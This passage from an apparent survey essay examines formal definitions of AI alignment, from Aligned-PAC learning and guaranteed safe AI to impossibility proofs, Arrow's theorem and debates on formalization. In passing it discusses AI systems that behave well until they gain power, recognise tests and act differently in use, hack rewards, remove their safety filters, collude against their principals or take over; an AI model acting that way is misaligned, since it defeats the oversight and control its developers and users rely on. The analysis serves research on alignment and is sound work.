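The AI would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across all the hypotheses. It would infer the utility function only from the user before the AI began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing what the user wants. Finding the agents depends on Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory whose hypotheses specify which computations the physical universe is running. A person would count as one of those computations.

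Kosoy describes the design as informal. If it worked, it would supply what Dewey's value learners lacked, a rule for inferring the right utility function from evidence about a person. That rule is still a research goal, so although Criterion A has a definite form, its content remains undefined for any real person.

### Passing requirements the system has not seen

Developers may not need to infer a person's whole utility function. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, represent what people want as a large collection of specific requirements and ask whether a system that meets some of them will meet the rest. This question matters to people who train models because, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* notes, a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting.

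One example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose that 99.9% of driving is routine and the rest is emergencies, and that model A's average loss is 0.01 lower than model B's on routine driving but 1 unit higher in emergencies. Model A is then much more likely to kill someone, even though its overall average loss is about 0.009 lower.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore define a requirement as a triple (ℓ, D, τ). Here ℓ is a loss function, D is a distribution of situations and τ is the highest acceptable average loss. They call these triples proxies, but "requirement" is their other word for them and is less confusing here. One requirement might limit the imitation loss on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in emergencies. A distribution 𝒯 over requirements represents everything the developers want. The aim is to find a model h that minimizes

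Pr over (ℓ, D, τ) from 𝒯 of [E over x from D of ℓ(h, x) > τ],

which is the probability that h fails a requirement drawn at random. Once a model meets a requirement, it gains nothing by doing better on it, so smoother driving on empty roads can't make up for collisions.

The framework is called Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard theory of whether success on sampled examples extends to new examples of the same kind. The *misalignment gap* is the difference between how badly h violates requirements drawn from 𝒯 and how badly it violates the ones used in training. Estimating the gap to within ε requires on the order of 1/ε² new requirements and a similar number of examples, and there is a proof that no method can do better in general.

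A simpler test works for accepting or rejecting a finished model. If each requirement allows a failure rate of 5%, developers can draw 600 new requirements from 𝒯, try the model on 35 examples of each, and accept it only if it fails on at most 5% of the examples for every requirement. A model whose true failure rate is above 15% on more than 1% of requirements has less than a 5% chance of passing. This holds for any kind of model and any training method, as long as developers fix the model before drawing the requirements.

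However, the test can easily reject good models. A model that fails 1% of the time on every requirement is well within the 5% limit. But with only 35 examples per requirement, it has about a 5% chance of failing at least twice on a given requirement, which puts its measured failure rate above the limit. Across 600 requirements, this will almost certainly happen at least once. More examples for each requirement would fix this.

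The main theorem about training concerns a method called proxy-boosting. It trains a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models met least well, and then picks one of the models at random whenever someone uses the system. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Some single model meets essentially every requirement with room to spare, by a margin γ.
- For any weighting of the training requirements, the training procedure finds a model whose weighted average loss is within ξ of the best possible, where ξ is less than γ.

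With ρ = γ − ξ and n training requirements, the method meets all of them with probability at least 1 − δ after

32 · log((n + 1)/δ) / ρ²

rounds. For 1,000 requirements, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 32,000 rounds, and each one involves training a model. This is a worst-case figure, but it would have to fall a long way before anyone could use the method on a large language model. The guarantee also applies to the average over the random choice, so if 1 model in 100 always crashed in emergencies, the system could still meet a 5% limit on crashes.

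The theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when learning carries over to requirements the system hasn't seen, which is the question they built their framework to address. They can test whether a given model has generalized, but they can't yet say how many training requirements a model needs to generalize.

Human values enter through 𝒯, but the framework doesn't say how to choose it. If 99 out of 100 requirements in 𝒯 are about comfort and one is about pedestrians, a car that ignores pedestrians meets 99% of the requirements. The paper suggests that an AI agent could write the requirements and look for missing ones, but the agent might have the same blind spots as the model it is testing. The theorems also apply only to the situations in D, so a model that can recognize a test could meet every requirement and then behave differently in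 use. Still, a list of requirements is easier for people to read, criticize and extend than a single reward function.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious of these proposals would replace testing with proof. David Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in 2024 under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
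- a *safety specification*, which states what must not happen;
- a *verifier*, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

If W is the set of probability distributions that the world model allows and φ is the specification, the guarantee could take the form

max over P in W of Pr_P(the system violates φ) ≤ ε.

As in infra-Bayesianism, using a set of distributions means that the model doesn't have to assign exact probabilities to everything.

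Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a road 1,000 times. In the world model, the chance of a collision is at most one in ten million per crossing if the robot waits for a ten-second gap in the traffic. The proof has to show that the robot's software always waits for such a gap. The chance of any collision is then at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁴. An untrusted AI could write both the software and the proof, because the verifier would reject a faulty proof.

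Dalrymple pursued this idea as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple argues that testing won't be reliable enough for AI systems that can find and exploit situations beyond human experience. One example comes from the board game Go, where Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to beat a program considered even stronger than AlphaGo by surrounding a ring of its stones, a threat the program failed to detect. Its results against other opponents had given little sign of this weakness.

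Go also has what a proof would need, since its rules are a perfect world model and "don't lose" is a perfect specification, whereas a city street has neither. If the road model leaves out cyclists, the proof about the delivery robot is still valid but doesn't cover the risk to them. More generally, the true probability of a violation is at most ε plus the probability that the real world lies outside W. If there is a 1% chance that the model has left out something important, reducing ε from one in ten thousand to one in a billion lowers this bound only from 1.01% to just over 1%.

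Dalrymple believes people will eventually be able to build mathematically robust models that humans can audit and that capture the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. This is a much stronger claim than the claim that proofs about AI systems are possible. Bengio (2023), in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, suggests basing guarantees on Bayesian posteriors, the probabilities an agent assigns after taking the evidence into account. That would allow for doubt about which model is right, but only among models that a person or an AI has thought of.

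Human values enter mainly through the specification. Engineers can often write one for a narrow task, such as limits on voltage and frequency for an AI that runs a power grid. Dalrymple accepts that formally verifying a fully general AI may be impossible, and proposes using such an AI to develop specifications and certifiable solutions for particular ambitious tasks. This makes the problem much more manageable, but someone still has to judge whether each specification covers the harms that matter, because an AI could meet the power grid specification by cutting off a hospital.

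## Impossibility proofs and what they cover

Dalrymple hopes to prove that particular AI systems are safe, while other researchers have tried to prove that nobody can guarantee alignment at all. Every such impossibility proof has to define alignment formally, so its result applies only to systems that fit the definition. In most cases the result depends almost entirely on one assumption, which developers can often avoid.

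### Programs that nobody can check

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) treats an AI as a program M that turns each input i into an output M(i). A second program, the judge J, takes the input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. M is aligned if J(i, M(i)) is true for every input. Melo and colleagues ask whether a verifier could take the code of any M and always report correctly whether M is aligned.

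No such verifier exists, for the same reason that Nayebi found that no general test for corrigibility exists: it would solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Suppose J forbids only tipping fruit into the bin. We can take any program P and write a robot program that runs P and bins the fruit if P stops. This robot takes a forbidden action only if P stops, so a verifier that could judge every such robot could also tell whether any program stops. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction with harm to humans as the forbidden action. Melo and colleagues also give a more direct argument, in which a robot contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the robot's own code. The robot then bins the fruit if the verdict is "aligned" and serves it if the verdict is "misaligned", so either verdict is wrong.

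Rice's theorem, from 1953, proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether a program is under 100 lines long.

The result depends on requiring the verifier to handle every program, including programs written to defeat it. It does not show that any particular program is beyond proof. If a robot's program serves an apple each day and contains no instruction for using the bin, anyone can prove that it never bins the fruit. Developers choose what to build, so they can restrict themselves to programs that come with proofs. Melo and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, and suggest starting with a finite set of provably aligned components and operations that preserve alignment. Combining the components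 through these operations yields infinitely many systems, each with its own proof of alignment.

An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps for each input, so it always stops. If its input has L bits, a verifier can try all 2^L inputs, though 100 bits would require about 10³⁰ runs. Running J on each output, and substituting a harmless output whenever J rejects one, takes far less computation. If J also always stops, the combined system is aligned by J's standard whatever the network does. But this guarantee is only as good as J, and Melo and colleagues accept that defining J is the main difficulty.

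The guarantee is weaker when an agent runs a network in a loop. The agent may never stop, and a judge that checks one output at a time might approve each apple in an order of ten thousand. Melo and colleagues suggest either a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps or a penalty for running too long that exceeds any possible reward. The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), gives formulas for the penalty. The counter seems safer because it works regardless of the agent's goals.

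The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with b bits of memory has 2^b states, so it must halt or repeat a state within 2^b steps. Checking that many steps is impractical for realistic values of b, so it matters more that developers can design systems whose properties can be proved.

Alfonseca and colleagues object that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, while a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program. But a robot that can simulate any program could still be provably unable to bin the fruit if a filter blocks that command. The same reply applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. A system can be unpredictable in most respects and still have one proven property.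 Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment very strictly, requiring a controller that stops the AI whenever it would do harm and lets it act in all other cases. This definition excludes controllers that sometimes block harmless actions, which most people would still want.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but argues that a general AI will keep rewriting itself. The paper models this rewriting as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether applying the rule once will change its safety status, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee.

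That conclusion is too strong. The theorem assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If every new version has to run behind the same filter, Φ never does this, and the guarantee holds even as the robot's behaviour changes. The theorem also assumes that Φ depends only on what a program does and not on how it is written, whereas a real system would edit its own code or weights. A capable AI might well try to remove the filter, but whether it would depends on the particular design and doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

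### Good behaviour that might end

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that testing can't establish alignment, and summarizes his argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. One AI might tell people the truth, while another tells the truth until a set moment when it gains power over humanity, and then lies. Everything we observe before that moment fits both. Infinitely many such functions fit any finite set of tests, so Arvan concludes that no research can show in advance which one a model has learned.

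Arvan is right that tests alone can't separate a robot that will always behave well from one that will misbehave later. Suppose we give probability 0.99 to the robot always serving the fruit, and 0.01 to it serving the fruit for 1,000 days and then starting to throw it away. After 1,000 days of good service, the probabilities are still 0.99 and 0.01.

Arvan's argument applies equally to any inductive inference. Every safe crossing of a bridge fits both "the bridge holds" and "the bridge holds until next Tuesday". The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point about emeralds in the 1950s. People trust bridges anyway, because they give little weight to a hypothesis that contains an arbitrary date. Solomonoff's prior also gives such a hypothesis less weight, since picking out one day in 1,000 takes about 10 extra bits, which makes the hypothesis about 1,000 times less likely from the start.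 If Arvan's argument showed that we can't know whether an AI is aligned, it would also show that we can't know whether a bridge is safe.

This reply doesn't remove the worry about AI. Unlike a bridge, which has no reason to wait until Tuesday to fail, an AI with goals its developers dislike has a good reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. The condition "until I have power" is also short, so a preference for simplicity doesn't count heavily against this behavior. How likely the behavior is depends on what training does to a model's goals, which we can't determine by counting the functions that fit the data.

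Arvan's proof also assumes that all evidence about a model comes from a finite sample of situations. But developers also have the weights. The weights of a fixed network determine its output for every input, so two networks that will behave differently next year can't have the same weights today. Researchers can only partly work out what the weights imply, though, so in practice Arvan's assumption is not far off. Arvan's remedy is to manage AI as societies manage people, with police, armies and social incentives. That relies on induction too, since people whom the police have deterred so far might still offend tomorrow.

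### Checking *The Alignment Trap*

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims to give five independent proofs that AI cannot be both safe and highly capable. A policy π turns inputs into outputs, and a function H assigns each output a harm of 0 or more. A policy is perfectly safe if H(π(x)) = 0 for every input x, and its alignment error ε is the share of inputs on which it causes harm. These definitions are reasonable, but most of Yao's conclusions don't follow from them.

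Yao claims to prove that robustly safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so that a random search would never find one. Suppose a network multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by a single weight w, and only outputs above 10 are harmful. Every w from −1 to 1 is then safe, and those weights fill an interval of length 2. Yao tries to show that every safe network has an unsafe one arbitrarily close by, which is false for w = 0.5. Even if it were true, it wouldn't imply zero volume. Every irrational number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, yet the irrational numbers take up the whole length of the number line. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) fell below a hazard threshold of 0.01, which is a small share but far from zero volume.

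Two more of the results assume this one. One of them is that training will almost never reach the safe set, under the added assumption that training follows a path with no tendency to head there. But training is directed at a target. The safe set's zero volume does not rule out reaching it, since a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl reaches a single point, which also has zero volume.

According to another theorem, only one policy in 2^(2^m) is safe, where m measures how flexible the system is. The theorem assumes that exactly one function is safe, which the definition of safety doesn't require. For example, if a robot faces 10 situations and 3 of its 4 actions are harmless in each, then 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%, of its policies are perfectly safe. The count is also wrong, because the paper defines m as a number of inputs, and there are only 2^m yes-or-no functions on m inputs. A function that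 is rare among all functions also isn't necessarily hard to build, since calculators can add even though only one function adds two numbers correctly.

The strongest result is that checking whether an arbitrary policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The proof builds a policy from a logical formula so that the policy is safe exactly when the formula is always true. The proof is sound and makes an efficient general checker very unlikely. But like Rice's theorem, it concerns a checker that must handle every policy, including those hardest to check.

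Yao proves the hardness only for error thresholds below 2^(−m). This range shrinks as m grows, and once m reaches 30, it no longer includes 10⁻⁹. Yao says that high-stakes systems need an error below 10⁻⁹, but wrongly concludes that this falls in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. Above the threshold, random testing can work. About 3 billion tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error is below 10⁻⁹, if the tests resemble real use and the system can't recognize them. Running that many tests and meeting both conditions would be hard, but not logically impossible.

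### Agreeing on many things at once

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, defines alignment as agreement reached by exchanging messages. The definition has five parameters:

- M, the number of objectives, each with a function that scores states from 0 to 1;
- N, the number of agents, both people and AIs;
- D, the number of possible states for each objective;
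- ε, how far apart two agents' expected scores may be;
- δ, the allowed probability of missing that target.

The agents start with different priors. They are aligned when, for every objective and every pair of agents, their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

Nayebi's most general result says that some problems require on the order of

M N² log(1/ε)

bits of communication, however clever the agents are. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), proves this with an example in which each agent holds a private number and they must all agree on a scaled sum. If one agent sends another only t bits about its number, the chance that they agree is at most 2ε · 2^t. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 6 bits are necessary.

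The N² factor seems to be a mistake. The proof multiplies the communication needed for one pair by the number of pairs, but a single message can serve many pairs. With 101 agents there are 5,050 pairs, yet one agent could collect a number from each of the other 100 and send them all the total, which takes 200 slightly longer messages. The dependence on M looks sound for unrelated objectives. Nayebi relies on it for the main conclusion, that encoding "all human values" is intractable and people should therefore agree on a short list, such as the ranked goals in Nayebi's work on corrigibility.

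The bound is not very demanding for ordinary numbers of values. At 6 bits each, one person and one AI could settle 1,000 unrelated objectives with 6,000 bits, less than a kilobyte. It becomes prohibitive only if M is astronomically large, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective. A world with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ states, and a brain couldn't store that many unrelated preferences. If the preferences follow from a smaller set of principles, communicating the principles is enough.

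D matters more in practice. For agents who update their beliefs gradually and use a particular method to find a common prior, Nayebi's lower bound rises to M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)], where ν measures how far apart their priors are. An algorithm that always reaches agreement needs on the order of

M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. For agents with limited computing power who learn by sampling, a dangerous state with probability e^(−D) can take about e^D samples to find. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces and that overseers should concentrate on the states that matter most for safety. The advice is sensible, but "inevitable" assumes that sampling is the only way to find rare dangers. A filter that blocks a dangerous action works however rarely the action would come up, and the Alignment Research Center's mechanistic estimates are an attempt to do better than sampling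 by using a network's structure.

All the agents in this framework use the same scoring functions. They disagree about which state they are in, so in principle they will always reach agreement if they talk enough. People who want different things may never agree, however much they talk.

### Combining several people's preferences

Most formalizations of alignment have a single H. Suppose instead that the robot buys one kind of fruit for three people to share:

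| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Apples | Oranges | Pears |
| Ben | Oranges | Pears | Apples |
| Cat | Pears | Apples | Oranges |

The group prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, and pears to apples, each by two votes to one. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the number for apples would have to be higher than itself.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible combination of people's rankings into one consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions:

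- if everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group;
- the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X and Y;
- no single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

The theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If the robot also had a measure of how strongly each person felt, it could add up their utilities. But a utility function describes the same preferences after we multiply all its values by ten, so the choice of units alone could let Ben's preferences decide every disagreement. Someone has to decide how to compare strength of feeling between people, because observing their choices doesn't settle it.

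Developers of language models already combine preferences, usually without deciding how. They ask many people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict the results. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that this forces incompatible values onto a common scale. If Ann, Ben and Cat supplied equal numbers of comparisons, a standard reward model would give all three fruits the same reward, as if the group were indifferent, although none of its members is. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that one reward function obviously can't represent a diverse society, and describes this as a limitation of AI alignment as a whole.

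*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) gives each person h a separate value function V_h over policies. It argues that no method can represent the full diversity of human values, run in a practical amount of time and resist manipulation all at once. This claim is partly about computing time, whereas Arrow's theorem holds however much computing power is available.

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any voting rule that can select at least three different options either has a dictator or sometimes lets people get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. The same problem can arise in assistance games, where the robot treats people's behaviour as evidence of what they want. A single person who shares the robot's objective has no reason to mislead it, but if the robot is serving Ann, Ben and Cat, Ben may exaggerate his dislike of apples to sway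 its choice.

Real systems meet Arrow's assumptions only when people have to share a decision. A robot that serves three people on separate plates can give each person their favourite fruit, and a chatbot can similarly adapt to each user. But the chatbot's developers still have to choose one policy on which requests it refuses, and an AI that runs a power grid can't give each household a different grid. Societies make shared decisions all the time, using voting rules that each violate at least one of Arrow's conditions. An AI can follow such a rule too, but someone has to choose which condition to give up.

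## Whether alignment should be stated as a mathematical problem

Arrow's theorem is exact, but people still have to choose a voting rule on other grounds. Some critics think alignment consists mostly of choices like this, so stating it as a mathematical problem misses the main issue. Supporters of formalization think that people who can't state a problem exactly probably don't understand it well enough to solve it.

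### A computer the size of Jupiter

In 2015 Nate Soares, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the best-known argument for formalizing alignment. MIRI's researchers chose problems by asking what they still couldn't solve if the task were far easier. For example, suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to factories and laboratories, and you want it to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. The goal is simple and computing power is no constraint, but nobody knows what program to run.

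The Jupiter computer could use a version of AIXI to do very well at answering questions about pictures, if an indestructible box showed the pictures, asked the questions and scored the answers. Each program that AIXI uses as a guess about the box outputs a score, so AIXI can use the programs without interpreting how they work. The goal of making diamond comes with no such score, so the computer would have to find carbon atoms bonded to four others in its own model of the world, and still manage this after learning that atoms are made of smaller particles. This is close to the problem of ontology identification in the ELK report.

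Soares compares alignment to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer could run it, and Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997. But Poe couldn't have started on a practical program, because he didn't have the idea of a search tree. MIRI's researchers believed that alignment was missing ideas of the same kind.

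Part of this argument is hard to dispute. A program that works on a laptop also works on a bigger computer, so if no program works on the Jupiter computer, none works on a laptop. But training now produces programs that nobody could have written by hand, such as neural networks that recognize cats even though nobody can define a cat in terms of pixels. Soares answers that trial and error can't provide enough confidence in a system smarter than people. In a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, a search process was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board with no radio waves would not have revealed this.

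Unlimited computing power makes alignment easier in some ways and harder in others. A fruit robot that considers only a handful of plans may never find the plan that involves the bin, while one that considers every plan certainly will. A solution for a computer with unlimited power therefore has to deal with dangers that a weaker system might not pose. That is a reasonable requirement for a method that has to work at any level of capability, but the method may not help much with next year's model.

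*Unbounded analysis*, an article defending the method, describes several ways it can go wrong. A theorist can write a symbol for "the ideal goodness of a chess move" and produce a paper that looks exact but gives no way to choose a move. A theorist can also hide the difficulty in a leftover term, as when an agent maximizes its expected reward plus the value of everything its actions do to its own hardware, with no rule for calculating that value. Dewey's P(U | h) is open to the same complaint. Or a theorist can simplify away the hard part. To study how an agent could trust a successor, we might let it simulate the successor exactly, but then the successor has to be smaller than the agent, which excludes the interesting case of a successor at least as large as the agent. The article's test is whether you could write the program given a big enough computer. It also treats a paper that was very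 easy to write as a warning sign.

MIRI made this kind of research, known as agent foundations, its focus in 2013. It turned to engineering-heavy work in 2017 and later put policy and communications first. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team. This history is evidence against expecting the method to produce results quickly. It doesn't refute the argument about Jupiter, since the problem may be hard and time may be short.

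### Problems that outsiders can work on

An exact statement also lets people who know nothing about AI contribute. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) invites mathematicians to do this and sorts open problems by field. In one problem, two programs read each other's code and then decide whether to cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A program that has to finish can search only for proofs up to some length k, and Levine asks how large k must be. A logician could work on this without a view on the risks of AI.

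A second problem starts from Richens and Everitt's theorem, which shows how to recover an agent's causal model from its exact policy in many altered environments. Levine asks how many experiments recovering the model takes if each one reveals only one randomly chosen action. The number could be large, because estimating one probability to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 trials. An answer would indicate whether anyone could use the theorem on a real system.

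"Logical Induction" (2016) shows that this approach can work on foundational questions. It gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. If these probabilities are treated as prices, no efficient trader with bounded risk can make unlimited profit by trading at them.

However, none of these results shows how to make an AI do what people want. Cooperation between FairBots could also be harmful because, as Levine points out, programs that can read each other might collude against the people they work for. Levine organizes the subject around whether an AI is legible, steerable and cooperative, and thinks that mathematicians could, with great effort, define and measure all three properties. But Levine accepts that many safety researchers feel these properties leave out something essential.

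### Whether there is one thing to define

The 2025 essay *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* argues that solving alignment makes no more sense than solving marriage. People could align an AI with its user, its developer's shareholders, a democratic majority, its engineers or some objective morality, and these targets would often conflict. People and AI systems will also keep changing, so alignment is something to maintain, like peace between countries.

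A commenter replied that a system good enough at maintaining and negotiating would count as a solution. A more general reply is that mathematics can describe tasks that never end. An engineer can prove that a heating system will keep a room within one degree of its target as long as the weather stays within certain limits. A regret bound likewise applies to conduct over an indefinite period. The essay's point about conflicting interests is stronger, because a theorem about serving H does not help in choosing H.

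Großmann (2026) makes a more detailed case in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that alignment is not well defined, that nobody can guarantee it across open-ended conditions even with a definite target, and that aligned systems could still do serious harm. The second claim rests largely on worst-case results, which do not apply to every system. The other two are more relevant to whether alignment should be formalized.

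Großmann warns against calling a system misaligned just because things turned out badly. Suppose an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, and everyone involved had wanted it to. If Transformers later caused a disaster, a judgement based on consequences would make the AI that invented them misaligned in retrospect. Großmann concludes that testing for misalignment requires fixing the target in advance, which is a good argument for stating the target more exactly.

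Großmann's hardest case is an AI that changes the values by which people judge it. Suppose H rates apples 6 and oranges 5. A year of apples would leave these ratings alone, but a year of oranges would change them to 3 and 9. The robot should serve apples if we judge by H's present ratings, but oranges if we judge each plan by the ratings H would have at the end of it, since oranges would then score 9 and apples 6. Stating the problem mathematically shows that a designer has to choose between these standards, but not which one is right. Kosoy's proposed design uses present ratings, because it infers the user's goals from the time before the AI could influence them. The 2026 algorithms for repeated assistance games don't address the choice, because they rely on the assumption that nothing the assistant does affects what H wants.

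The claim that aligned systems can do harm implies a limit on what any definition for a single model can achieve. In one of Großmann's examples, a small group of hackers encounters unfamiliar software and would normally give up, but an AI explains the software, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each piece of help is acceptable by itself, but together they make the attack possible. Researchers could write a separate specification for groups of people and AIs, but Großmann says that proofs about each member wouldn't show that the group meets it.

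*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats alignment as a governance question about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. LaCroix borrows from the economics of delegation, where one person acts on behalf of another, and traces misalignment to badly specified objectives, unequal information and conflicts between the people affected. Economists have studied the first two mathematically for decades without supposing that their theorems could replace courts or regulators. Alignment could likewise be handled partly with mathematics and partly by institutions.

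### Values that nobody can write down

LaCroix also holds that nobody can specify an objective function completely and correctly. Many machine learning researchers would agree and say that an AI has to learn values from examples because no formula could express them. If so, trying to state alignment mathematically might look like programmers' earlier attempts to write rules for recognizing cats.

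This is a strong objection to QACI and similar attempts to write out a goal, but a weak one to formalization in general. Nobody has a formula for a handwritten 7, yet learning theory gives the number of examples a program needs to recognize one reliably, under certain assumptions. Assistance games and Aligned-PAC learning similarly treat values as an unknown, θ or 𝒯, and the aim is to prove something about the process of learning them. The difficulty is then in the assumptions about how people's behaviour reveals what they want, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

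Leaving a term undefined can also cause problems. Levine gives the example of a company that wants its recommendations to benefit users, never says what "benefit" means, and measures success by time spent on the platform. Content that leaves people angry or addicted can then score well. The system optimizes something whether or not the term is defined, and a definition at least gives people something to criticize.

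### A careful definition in words

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to say precisely what it would mean to solve the alignment problem without using any mathematics. On Carlsmith's account, people have solved it if they have

- avoided a bad takeover by AI, meaning one flagrantly contrary to the intentions and interests of the people who design and use it;
- built superintelligent agents of the dangerous kind, which plan over long periods and understand their strategic situation;
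- gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence;
- become able to get a significant part of those benefits from such agents.

Never building the agents would avoid the problem without solving it. Keeping them locked in a box would handle the problem but lose most of the benefits.

Carlsmith's definition doesn't require an AI to share anyone's values. Controlling an AI while getting good work out of it would count as a solution. He left this requirement out because he thinks too many people judge proposals by whether they would make it safe to give an AI unlimited power. Leaving it out avoids much of the dispute about whose values to use, although people could still disagree about which takeovers are bad. A solution also doesn't have to work for every more capable system that might come later.

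A formal version might say that the probability of a bad takeover is at most ε, that people obtain at least a share β of the possible benefits, and that at least some fixed part of this comes from the agents. Most of the value of writing it this way would come from the questions it raises. One is whether ε applies to a single agent for a year or to all of them for as long as they exist. If 20 agents each have an independent 1% chance per year of taking over, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is

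1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Two people could accept Carlsmith's definition and still disagree about whether that world had solved the problem. Writing the definition in symbols would also show a trade-off between ε and β, which his wording mentions only through terms such as "significant".

They wouldn't supply a test for takeover or a way to measure the benefits of superintelligence. A formula with a symbol for each would have the fault that *Unbounded analysis* warns about. For now the definition is probably more useful in words, as a check on whether a narrower formal problem is relevant. For example, a proof that an agent never resists shutdown would help with the first condition but not the last two.

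### Pointing mathematicians at the problem

Even if formal problems are useful, they may draw effort away from more important questions that nobody can yet state. This concern came up in July 2026 in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum discussion about mathematicians who feared that AI would soon make their work pointless. The original poster reported that colleagues were asking what to do, and that leading mathematicians were joining OpenAI without having thought about the risk of extinction. The poster mainly hoped that they would hear the arguments before taking such jobs, and called recruiting them to work on alignment "much more of a stretch goal".

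Other participants considered whether recruitment could work. A researcher who posts as TsviBT argued that it isn't feasible to direct people to the parts of the problem that matter. In TsviBT's experience, few people will keep working on a large, unclear question for years while continuing to revise their basic ideas, and most drift back to what is already well understood. TsviBT thought alignment was more a philosophical problem than a mathematical one, and that three times as much alignment research as had been done in the past two decades would not come close to solving it. TsviBT also thought mathematicians might do more good by working on ways to increase human intelligence.

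Another participant said that many of the problems are ill-defined or too hard. For example, some theories of decision-making need to say what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. No such situation exists to study, so someone first has to decide, on philosophical grounds, what properties an answer should have. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems agreed. Others recommended the Alignment Research Center, Kosoy's programme and work funded by ARIA, and Levine announced a public collection of open problems.

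TsviBT's claim is an impression, and TsviBT admitted it might be mistaken, but it fits what happened when researchers asked outsiders for help. Entrants for the ELK prize had to solve a problem that contained an undefined term, and none of them solved it. Wentworth and Lorell stated their question about natural latents in full, and strangers found a fatal flaw in one proof and later improved another. Outsiders seem to be much better at helping with stated problems than at working out what to state.

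The stated problems may still be the wrong ones. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Xiaoyu He as saying that many unsolved problems in AI safety are "substantively mathematical", and that mathematicians tend to cope with heavy things by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles". Choosing problems carefully can reduce this risk. Soares's filters were meant to exclude problems that others would solve anyway, or that people could safely leave to a machine. But people have to apply such filters honestly, and they can easily justify an elegant problem after choosing it.

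### AI mathematicians and the supply of questions

In December 2024, *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* predicted that AI models would soon write proofs in Lean at a nearly superhuman level. Progress would then depend more on asking good questions than on answering them. The post urged researchers to agree on formal definitions and prepare banks of 100 to 1,000 questions each. It called for formal proofs because models at the time tended to hide gaps in their arguments. Its author, an undergraduate, then tried to start the work and found that the Lean community hadn't formalized most of the necessary objects, such as Nash equilibria and much of complexity theory. The author gave this as the reason no question bank existed.

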